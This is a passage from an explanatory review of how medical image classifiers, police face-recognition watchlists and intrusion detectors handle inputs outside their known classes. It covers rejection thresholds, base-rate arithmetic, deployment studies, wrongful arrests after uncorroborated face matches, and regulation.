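However, a doctor who knows which diagnoses the software covers may notice that a condition is missing and ignore the result. For example, many skin classifiers leave out psoriasis and eczema, which dermatologists see often.

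A direct experiment would show doctors the same unlisted disease under three conditions: with no advice, with a closed-set classifier's wrong label, and with the answer "unknown". It would record what they would do for the patient in each case. None of the reader studies above did this, so *f* has not been measured for unlisted diseases.

### PolypSAM-Open and surgical tools

In *PolypSAM-Open*, Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) designed a rejection system with automation bias in mind. Their software outlines polyps, bowel growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopy images. Surgical instruments often appear in these images, and ordinary software may neatly outline a wire snare as if it were a polyp.

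The network summarises each picture as a list of 64 numbers, *z*, and compares it with *p*, a running average of the lists for polyp pictures. During training, the penalty for a polyp picture is

‖*z* − *p*‖²

This pulls polyp pictures towards *p*. The training set contained no pictures of instruments. Instead, Hasan and colleagues replaced 15% of the polyp pictures with random noise, for which the penalty is

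max(0, 2 − ‖*z* − *p*‖)²

This penalty pushes noise away until it is at least 2 units from *p*. In use, the system gives a warning if an image is farther from *p* than a chosen threshold.

After training, polyps averaged 0.02 units from *p*, instruments 0.17 and noise 2.29. The instruments were much closer to *p* than the noise was, but the polyps were packed so tightly that most instruments could still be told apart from them. The AUROC for separating 590 pictures of instruments from 120 of polyps was 95%, compared with 43% for similar software without the rejection training.

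Scores based on the outline itself did much worse, ranging from 51% for softmax probability to 68% for energy. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the instruments' sharp edges, which the software outlines with confidence.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of polyp pictures, the system warned about 79% of the instruments. About 99% of its warnings were correct, but only because instruments made up 83% of the test pictures. If instruments made up 10% of 1,000 pictures, the system would give 79 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so only 64% of its warnings would be correct. Frequent false warnings might lead doctors to ignore the system. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this kind of rejection algorithmic aversion.

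Hasan and colleagues evaluated only the model. They call the benefit to doctors a "design rationale" and say they did not test it in a clinical or user study. They also compared images from two collections, so some of the separation could come from differences between the collections rather than from the instruments.

Instruments are also a poor test of automation bias, because an endoscopist who has just inserted a snare is unlikely to mistake it for a polyp even if the software outlines it. An unfamiliar growth that resembles a polyp would be a much better test. The system takes 166 milliseconds per image, so it would also need to run faster to keep up with colonoscopy video, which shows a new frame every 33 to 40 milliseconds.

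### A skin cancer tool in the NHS

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the first three months of use of a tool called DERM at a hospital trust in north-west England. From November 2024, the tool assessed 1,230 lesions that family doctors had referred as possible skin cancers.

DERM can give seven diagnoses: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma in situ (confined to the surface layer of the skin), basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, atypical mole and "benign". The "benign" label covers any harmless condition, so it is correct for psoriasis, which has no label of its own. None of the seven labels is correct for a rare cancer such as Merkel cell carcinoma.

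Dermatologists later biopsied 318 lesions for which no human had reviewed the software's diagnosis before the appointment. The software had given the precise diagnosis for 91 (29%), and the dermatologists for 196 (62%). The software had identified the right broad type of lesion in 164.

Some of the software's 227 imprecise or wrong diagnoses may have been open-set errors, but Earnshaw and colleagues do not distinguish final diagnoses on the software's list from those not on it. Part of the inaccuracy was also deliberate. The software may report "melanoma" for a lesion that is probably a mole, because missing a melanoma is worse than an unnecessary appointment.

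The study does identify the cancers that the software placed in a lower-risk category:

| Software's diagnosis | Biopsy result | Number of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Basal cell carcinoma | 3 |
| Benign | Squamous cell carcinoma | 1 |
| Actinic keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma | 2 |
| Actinic keratosis | Melanoma | 1 |

All seven were ordinary errors, because the software had a label for each of these cancers. This supports the argument that the most familiar ways to miss a skin cancer involve known diseases. Dangerous open-set errors may have gone undetected, however, because most of the lesions the software labeled benign were not biopsied. Three months may also be too short to encounter a rare cancer.

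Earnshaw and colleagues worry that inaccurate diagnoses could influence dermatologists, and suggest that the software show only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". This would also remove some open-set errors. For example, a Merkel cell carcinoma that would have been mislabelled "melanoma" would be correctly labelled "malignant". But broad labels give doctors less help with the exact diagnosis. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, a single probability of malignancy did not improve participants' accuracy across the seven diagnoses.

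### Melanoma scores during appointments

*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) tested how dermatologists used an algorithm's melanoma score while seeing patients. The algorithm had won ISIC's 2020 contest. The dermatologists had already decided to biopsy the study's 603 lesions, 95 of which were melanomas. After seeing the score, they said whether they would still biopsy the lesion, but every lesion was biopsied regardless of their answer.

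After seeing the scores, the dermatologists would have skipped the biopsy for 171 of the 508 lesions that were not melanoma. They would also have missed four invasive melanomas, even though three of them scored above the algorithm's warning threshold.

The results for other kinds of lesion are more relevant to unlisted diseases. The algorithm only distinguishes melanoma from everything else, so a basal cell carcinoma is not strictly an unknown class, and a low score would have been correct. Yet all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas scored above the warning threshold. Although these warnings were for the wrong cancer, a biopsy was still the right action, and the dermatologists would have biopsied all 22 lesions.

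The algorithm raised false alarms more often on some other harmless lesions than on moles. About 45% of moles scored above the threshold, compared with 74% of seborrhoeic keratoses and 87% of lentigines. After seeing the scores, the dermatologists would have spared 151 of 312 moles from biopsy, but only 15 of 146 other lesions, a group that excludes carcinomas and atypical mole-like growths. The algorithm was thus most useful for moles, which skin classifiers are usually trained on in large numbers.

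### Chest X-ray tools with a fixed list of findings

Commercial chest X-ray software typically looks for a fixed list of findings. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* checked emergency patients' X-rays for findings the software wasn't trained on, including an enlarged heart, a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), a hiatal hernia and material left by surgery. Earlier studies it cites looked at other unlisted findings, such as fractures and free air in the abdomen.

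These findings differ greatly in severity. Surgical clips may need no action, while a widened mediastinum can indicate a torn aorta and free air can indicate a perforated bowel. A single count of missed findings would hide this difference.

The review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* argues that software may omit an unfamiliar finding or flag it without giving an answer, and may be wrong if its design forces it to answer. The review says that researchers have repeatedly observed this limitation in clinical use, but its example is a model moved to a hospital with different scanners and patients, which involves a change in the images rather than a new disease.

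If chest X-ray software leaves an unlisted finding unmarked, a radiologist can still find it. The risk is greater when software reports apparently normal scans without a radiologist, because nobody checks whether the "normal" label is wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes similar choices in mammography, where AI can replace one of two readers, sort scans by risk or assist a radiologist. An unlisted disease can lead the AI to mislead a radiologist it is assisting, and it can also affect who looks at the scan when the AI replaces a reader or sorts scans.

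Overall sensitivity is a poor measure of the safety of automatic reporting. Suppose 1,000 abnormal scans include 950 with findings on the software's list and 50 with unlisted findings. If the software recognises 99% of the listed group as abnormal but only half of the unlisted group, its overall sensitivity is 96.6%. It misses about 35 scans, and 25 of these show unlisted findings. An evaluation needs to report which findings the software missed, how serious they were and whether they were on its list.

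### COVID-19 as an unknown class

COVID-19 was an unknown class for every chest X-ray classifier trained only on images from before late 2019. Whether it caused an open-set error depended on what the labels described. Software that reported visible findings could correctly mark cloudy areas in the lungs of a patient with COVID-19, but software that had to choose between, say, bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis and a healthy lung would be wrong whichever it chose.

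An epidemic also raises the share of patients with an unknown disease, which can change whether the classifier should reject an image. Suppose an X-ray is equally typical of known diseases and the new one. With the earlier penalty of 5 for a false acceptance, the classifier should diagnose a known disease if 1% of patients have the new disease, but reject the same image if 20% do.

COVID-19 is good evidence that important new diseases can appear after a classifier is trained. Software that correctly flagged COVID-19 scans as unfamiliar would have sent many more scans to radiologists just as hospitals were filling up. To estimate how many patients were harmed by wrong labels, researchers would need to run software from 2019 on scans from early 2020 and compare what doctors did with and without its output. Much of the research on AI and COVID-19 instead concerned new classifiers that treated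 the disease as a known class.

### Safeguards outside the model

Clinics can keep some unsuitable patients away from a classifier. In the NHS study, DERM could not assess children or patients with four or more lesions. It also could not assess lesions that were ulcerated, larger than 2.3 cm, previously biopsied, on the genitals, palms or soles, or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. Some of these limits could prevent errors like those in the 2019 contest, where algorithms often labelled scars as cancer.

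However, staff can apply such limits only to what they know before the diagnosis, such as a patient's age or a lesion's size. They cannot exclude patients with Merkel cell carcinoma from a tool for suspicious lesions, because nobody yet knows which patients have it. Warnings have a similar weakness. *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a skin cancer device for primary care in 2024, the agency noted limited data on darker skin and advised caution. Doctors can act on that warning because they can see a patient's skin colour, but a warning about rare diseases would not tell them which patients have one.

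Tschandl and colleagues provide some evidence about what happens without strict limits. They tested their network on 1,521 photographs that patients had taken themselves, including poor images and kinds of lesion missing from the training set. Its specific diagnoses were correct 53.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on the usual images. It still identified 95.2% of patients with skin cancer, at a specificity of 59.2%. Errors in naming a lesion may therefore do less harm when the software is used only to decide who needs an appointment. But the sample included no melanomas and few cancers of any kind.

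Earnshaw and colleagues report that 208 of the 1,230 lesions (17%) went to a human reviewer because the image was unsuitable for the software. Image checks can remove blurred photographs, but they cannot detect when a clear photograph shows a disease that is not on the software's list.

Human review of the software's decisions can catch both ordinary and open-set errors. In the NHS study, dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 other lesions that the software would have discharged. They discharged 231 and called in 80 for appointments, which led to 35 biopsies and the discovery of the four cancers that the software had classified as benign. Each cancer found took about 78 remote reviews, 20 appointments and nine biopsies. Using the software avoided appointments for 274 of the 1,230 lesions, so the hospital saved some work despite the reviews.

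An open-set classifier could reduce the reviewing by sending specialists only the cases it rejects, but this may still be a lot of work. For the best skin system that Roy and colleagues tested, the earlier estimates for 1,000 patients imply these totals:

| Threshold | Cases sent to a specialist | Unlisted diseases among them | Unlisted diseases not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 74% of unlisted cases | 338 | 148 | 52 |
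| Catches 92% of unlisted cases | 602 | 184 | 16 |

The stricter threshold sends 264 more patients to specialist review and finds 36 more unlisted diseases. If each review took five minutes, the extra reviews would take 22 hours of specialist time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those 36 diseases are and on who waits longer, since a queue also delays care for patients with known cancers.

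Referral also relies on the specialist doing better than the software. In the study by Combalia and colleagues, dermatologists recognised only 26% of unknown images as outside the listed diagnoses, although a dermatologist who can examine the patient and order a biopsy should do much better than one looking at a single picture.

Hospitals can keep looking for errors after they adopt a tool, but errors on rare diseases take longer to find. If a dangerous unlisted disease affects one in 2,000 referred patients, a hospital with 1,230 patients has a 46% chance of seeing even one case, and it would need about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance. Hospitals that use the same product could find cases sooner by pooling their records.

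Monitoring can also miss errors because hospitals don't biopsy every patient. If the software labels an unlisted disease "melanoma", the patient will probably have a biopsy and the hospital will discover the mistake, but a patient whose unlisted disease is labeled "benign" may go home without one. Biopsy records will therefore contain many of the needless alarms but few of the missed diseases. To estimate both, a hospital would have to follow a sample of discharged patients and record whether each final diagnosis was on the software's list.

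### US and EU rules

US and EU regulators assess medical software for the purpose its manufacturer states. US rules for several types of image-analysis software require the labelling to describe when the device may fail, such as when image quality is poor, but do not require the software to offer an "unknown" answer. US doctors can generally use a device outside its stated purpose if they judge this appropriate.

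The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Using a product on a patient with an unlisted disease is often not misuse. If a product is intended to assess suspicious skin lesions in adults, that includes an adult whose lesion turns out to be a Merkel cell carcinoma. Rules about inputs outside the intended use therefore cover a child's lesion or a photograph of the wrong body part more clearly than they cover a near unknown such as this carcinoma.

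The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to health. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

Manufacturers in both places must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with some other incidents. These reports are unlikely to reveal many open-set errors. The software may have worked as designed, and the patient may get the right diagnosis months later at another hospital, where nobody knows what the software's output was. The FDA's public database classifies reports by device, type of malfunction and effect on the patient, but not by whether the patient's disease was on the software's list.

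## Face recognition and computer security

Unknown classes are far more common in police camera searches for wanted people than in any clinic, because the software compares each face with a watchlist and nearly everyone who walks past isn't on it.

### Searching a watchlist

Researchers call this task open-set identification. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system measures how similar that list is to the one stored for each person on the watchlist. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, the system alerts an officer. Each listed person is a known class and everyone else is unknown, so an alert about an unlisted person is a false acceptance.

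The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial face recognition algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates:

FPIR = searches for unlisted people that return anyone at or above the threshold / all searches for unlisted people

FNIR = searches for listed people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold / all searches for listed people

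The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is another name for the false acceptance rate. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) counts both false rejections and ordinary errors, because a search for a wanted person fails whether the system returns nobody or somebody else. Raising the threshold lowers FPIR and raises FNIR. Operators usually set the threshold to meet a target FPIR, which may depend on how many alerts their staff can review.

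False alerts also become more common as the watchlist grows. If two photographs of different people match with probability FMR (the false match rate), and the list has *N* people, NIST gives the approximation

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ ≈ *N* × FMR

The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* puts the Metropolitan Police watchlist at about 17,000 people. To keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.1% with that list, the algorithm could wrongly match only about one in 17 million pairs of strangers. Doubling the list would double the false alerts, although NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms don't scale this way.

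Adding a disease to a classifier has a different effect from adding a name to a watchlist. Adding psoriasis to a skin classifier makes every patient with psoriasis a known case instead of an unknown one. A new name on a watchlist removes only one person from the unlisted population, and it slightly raises the chance of a false match for millions of others.

The best algorithms make few errors on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives an FNIR of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC at an FPIR of 0.1%. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, claimed that it ranked first in most of NIST's tests and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims, and the number of remaining errors can't be calculated from a relative improvement alone.

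### Why a 0.1% error rate can be too high

Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people, five of whom are on the watchlist. The system has an FPIR of 0.1% and detects 90% of listed people. It will raise about 50 false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be right.

| System | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR 0.1%, detects 90% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
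| FPIR 0.1%, detects 100% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| FPIR 0.01%, detects 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| FPIR 0.0003%, detects 90% | 0.15 | 4.5 | 97% |

Almost all the alerts come from the 49,995 unlisted people, so cutting FPIR helps a great deal and perfect detection would barely help. The last row uses a rate the Metropolitan Police report from street use.

### Results from police use

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The deployments led to 962 arrests, none after a false alert.

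Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) describes similar results from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, over the next six months. A trial on London's railways went much worse. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but the technology produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

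| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Approximate FPIR | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 12 months | Over 3,000,000 | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 |
| Croydon, 6 months | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 |
| Railway trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0 |

Croydon and the railway trial had almost the same rate of false alerts per face. In Croydon, less than 1% of alerts were false, if each arrest followed a separate true alert, while the only match reported on the railway was wrong. This difference could be because fewer wanted people used those stations or because the system missed them, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts. Field trials measure false alerts well because an officer can check each one, but nobody counts the wanted people who pass unnoticed.

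Earlier London deployments looked more like the first row of the worked example. South East Londoner reports that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. Some of that improvement probably comes from better algorithms and some from stricter thresholds or better camera placement.

### Differences between demographic groups

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, but false matches can be much more common in some groups than in others. NIST used photographs from visa-like applications to search a gallery of 349,746 people who had crossed a border. For one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times higher for women born in East Asia than for women born in eastern Europe, and about 19 times higher for women born in West Africa. For another algorithm, neither group's rate was more than three times that of the eastern European women.

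Part of the difference comes from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. An unlisted East Asian woman therefore had more chances of matching someone similar. If false matches mostly pair women from the same region, dividing each group's rate by its number of women reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold but widens the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. This calculation is rough because some people had several photographs. NIST also warns that the original rates may not carry over to other galleries.

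In London, eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were Black. The force told BBC News, in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If that share were below about half, and everyone scanned were equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be less than 5%. The force would also need to consider the watchlist, because a list with more Black people on it gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

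Medical studies could copy this kind of reporting, because a false acceptance rate averaged over all patients can hide a much higher rate among people with dark skin. To measure that rate, a study would need more patients with dark skin than Roy and colleagues had.

### Wrongful arrests

The most direct example of an open-set error leading to an arrest comes from a casino in Reno, Nevada. In September 2023, the casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph, but a police officer still arrested him. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* (2026) reports that the officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none.

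Local press coverage suggested that the software had reported a match with 100% certainty. A similarity score can't show that because, according to NIST, these scores are not probabilities of a match, and each developer chooses its own scale.

Other wrongful arrests began with an investigative search, in which police submit a picture of a suspect they can't identify. NIST (2019) treats this as a search with no threshold. The system returns the most similar people in the database, however weak the similarity, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the suspect. The system therefore behaves like a closed-set classifier, and every name it returns is wrong if the suspect isn't in the database.

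Face recognition software listed Robert Dillon, a Florida man, among the possible matches for a suspect filmed at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Dillon sued in June 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* (2026), his lawsuit alleges that the investigating officer treated the result as almost certain and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.

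US marshals arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, and prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December. According to her account in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had never been to North Dakota, and she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective sought the warrant based on an uncorroborated match from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police.

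A neighbouring police force reportedly saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026), which cites the lawsuit and a Fox News report. If so, both forces faced the same software error, but only one made an arrest based on it. Fargo officials acknowledged investigative mistakes in March 2026.

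The chance of a wrongful arrest after a search is therefore a product:

P(wrongful arrest) = P(false match) × P(police arrest without adequate checks, given a false match)

Better software reduces the first factor but could increase the second, because officers who rarely see a false match may stop checking for one. City attorneys in Reno wrote that police considered the casino's software so reliable that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. In London, the second factor was zero for arrests in the year to September 2025, but stops can still go badly. In 2024, officers there held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them several identity documents.

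Lawyers and researchers know of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because some victims may never learn that police used the technology. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches.

Courts have begun to examine the checks on face recognition matches as well as the software. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the US constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI match. The judge did not decide whether the detective being sued is liable. According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of using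 matches only as leads.

### New malware and new attacks

Security software deals with the opposite mixture of inputs, in which most programs and network connections are harmless and familiar, and the unknown class is a rare new attack. A closed-set system can label the attack harmless and let it proceed, or mistake it for a familiar family of malware (malicious programs that share code). In the second case, the system may still block the program, but the security team could clean up the wrong things afterwards. A classifier can make the same two kinds of mistake with a rare skin cancer by calling it a mole or a melanoma.

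An intrusion detector monitors a computer network for attacks. One kind, called an anomaly detector, learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm about everything else. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why even a very accurate detector of this kind can be useless. He considered a network with a million activity records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves ten records, so only 20 records in a million are part of an attack.

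Suppose the detector flags 70% of the attack records and one harmless record in 1,000. It raises 14 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so 1.4% of its alarms are correct. If it flags only one harmless record in 100,000, it raises about ten false alarms a day, and 58% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's performance more than its ability to spot attacks does.

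The arithmetic is the same as for the watchlist, but the common error there is false acceptance of an unlisted person, while an anomaly detector's is false rejection of a kind of activity it had learned. Medical rejectors face the problem Axelsson described. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 60% of the rejector's "unknown" answers would be right if 200 cases were unknown, but only 11% if 20 were.

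### Experiments with unseen attacks

Security researchers simulate new attacks the way medical researchers simulate new diseases, by leaving some classes out of training. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) took eight families of Android malware and left out each one in turn. They trained a network to place programs from the same family close together and programs from different families far apart. Their system measured how far a new program lay from the centre of each family, relative to the usual spread of distances within that family.

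Suppose programs in the nearest family typically lie 1 unit from its centre, and the usual deviation from that distance is 0.2. A new program 2 units away is five deviations out, above the cutoff of 3.5, so the system flags it as unfamiliar. If the usual deviation were 0.4, the same program would be 2.5 deviations out, and the system would accept it.

The average F1 score for detecting the missing family was about 0.96. The best systems for detecting unlisted skin diseases perform far worse, probably because programs in one malware family share code, while two cases of one skin disease share only a cause. The test also used families that existed when the researchers built it, so it doesn't measure how the system would do against someone who knew how it worked.

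An older contest shows how new attacks can pass as harmless. The 1999 KDD Cup asked entrants to sort connections on a simulated military network into normal traffic and four groups of attack. The test included 14 types of attack that were absent from training. Elkan (2000), in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning*, gives the winning entry's results:

| Type of connection | Share the winner labelled correctly |
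|---|---|
| Normal | 99.5% |
| Denial of service (flooding a computer with traffic) | 97% |
| Probing for weaknesses | 83% |
| Gaining a local user's powers from outside | 8% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers from inside | 13% |

The winner labelled about 90% of the outside break-ins normal, and most of those connections came from types of attack that were missing from the training data. The group also had few training examples, so the new types don't explain all of the failure. The most common new type misused a protocol for managing network equipment, and its records probably looked much like ordinary management traffic. This is the most dangerous kind of near unknown, because nobody responds to connections labelled normal.

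The organisers weighted the errors by their likely harm. The penalty was 4 points for labelling one of these break-ins normal and 1 or 2 points for a false alarm about normal traffic. The 2019 skin contest did not weight errors by harm.

In computer security, attackers deliberately try to avoid detection, which is mostly not a problem in medicine. They can test a new malicious program against security products they have bought and alter it until it passes. They can also copy features of harmless software, which makes the attack look more like the known class. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that intrusion detection is harder than most uses of machine learning because attackers adapt and errors have serious consequences. They added that machine learning is better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding new ones.

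A skin disease doesn't change its appearance in response to a classifier, so a rejection threshold that works in a clinic should keep working until the patients or equipment change. However, a dermatology service may wait years for its second case of a rare cancer, while security companies can collect thousands of samples of a new malware family within days.

### Costs compared

| | Face watchlist | Intrusion detection | Medical classifier |
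|---|---|---|---|
| How common unknowns are | Nearly everyone scanned | Very rare | About one case in five in the consultations Roy and colleagues used |
| What an unknown input needs | No action | Blocking and investigation | Diagnosis and care |
| Harm from a false acceptance | A stop, or in the worst cases months in jail | A successful attack or the wrong clean-up | A needless biopsy or delayed treatment |
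| Harm from a false rejection | A wanted person walks on | An analyst's time | An extra appointment or a longer wait |
| Whether the unknown adapts | Seldom | Yes | No |

These differences call for very different thresholds. Take the earlier rule for when a classifier should name a known class, and suppose for simplicity that its top answer is always right if the class is known. With π as the share of inputs from known classes, *k* and *u* as how common similar images are among known and unknown inputs, and *c*_o and *c*_r as the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, the system should accept when

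*k*/*u* ≥ (*c*_o/*c*_r) × (1 − π)/π

In the watchlist example, five people in 50,000 are listed. If the two errors are equally harmful, a match must be about 10,000 times as typical of listed people as of unlisted ones to justify an alert. In a clinic where 80% of patients have known diseases, the required ratio is only 0.25. Even if a false acceptance were ten times as harmful as a false rejection, the ratio would be 2.5. A clinic that used a police threshold would reject many patients whom the classifier could have diagnosed correctly.

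The harm from each error also varies more within a field than this table shows. Most false alerts in London delay the person by a few minutes at most, while Lipps spent more than five months in jail.

### Which safeguards transfer to medicine

Police policies that treat a match as a lead needing corroboration transfer well to medicine, where doctors already take a biopsy before treating a suspected cancer. Lipps and Osorio, however, allege in their complaints that detectives didn't follow existing policies of this kind. A hospital would do better to build the check into its procedure, so that nobody can start treatment or discharge a patient on the software's label alone. Police need to verify only alerts, because they need do nothing about an unlisted person whom the system ignores. A hospital also has to check reassuring labels, because a patient whose unlisted cancer is labeled "benign"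 needs someone to look again.

Testing on real unknowns transfers less well to medicine. NIST can measure FPIR by searching for hundreds of thousands of people who aren't in the gallery and who resemble the strangers a camera will scan later. A hospital can't sample future unlisted diseases this way, so any false acceptance rate it measures holds only for the diseases it tested.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a way to tell whether a person is in a face database using more than the top match score. Databases often hold several photographs of each person. If the top match is correct, the matched person's other photographs should also rank near the top, whereas after a false match they are likely to be scattered further down. A second classifier is trained on these rankings to predict whether the person in the new picture is in the database.

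A skin classifier could run a similar check by testing whether the new image resembles many training images of melanoma or only one unusual one. This is close to the nearest-neighbour scores that medical researchers already use. The check would probably work less well than it does for faces, because melanomas vary more than photographs of one person.

Security teams often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can't do damage, and watch how it behaves. The closest medical equivalent is another test, such as a biopsy, but a biopsy can hurt or scar the patient, so a hospital can't order one for every unfamiliar image. Companies also share samples of new threats with each other, and medicine has a better equivalent for this in pooled hospital records.

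Face recognition differs most from medicine in what should happen after a correct "unknown". The Metropolitan Police immediately delete the face data of anyone who isn't wanted, and that person needs no follow-up. A clinic that didn't follow up would send a sick patient home without a diagnosis. An open-set medical classifier is useful only if someone then diagnoses the patients it rejects.
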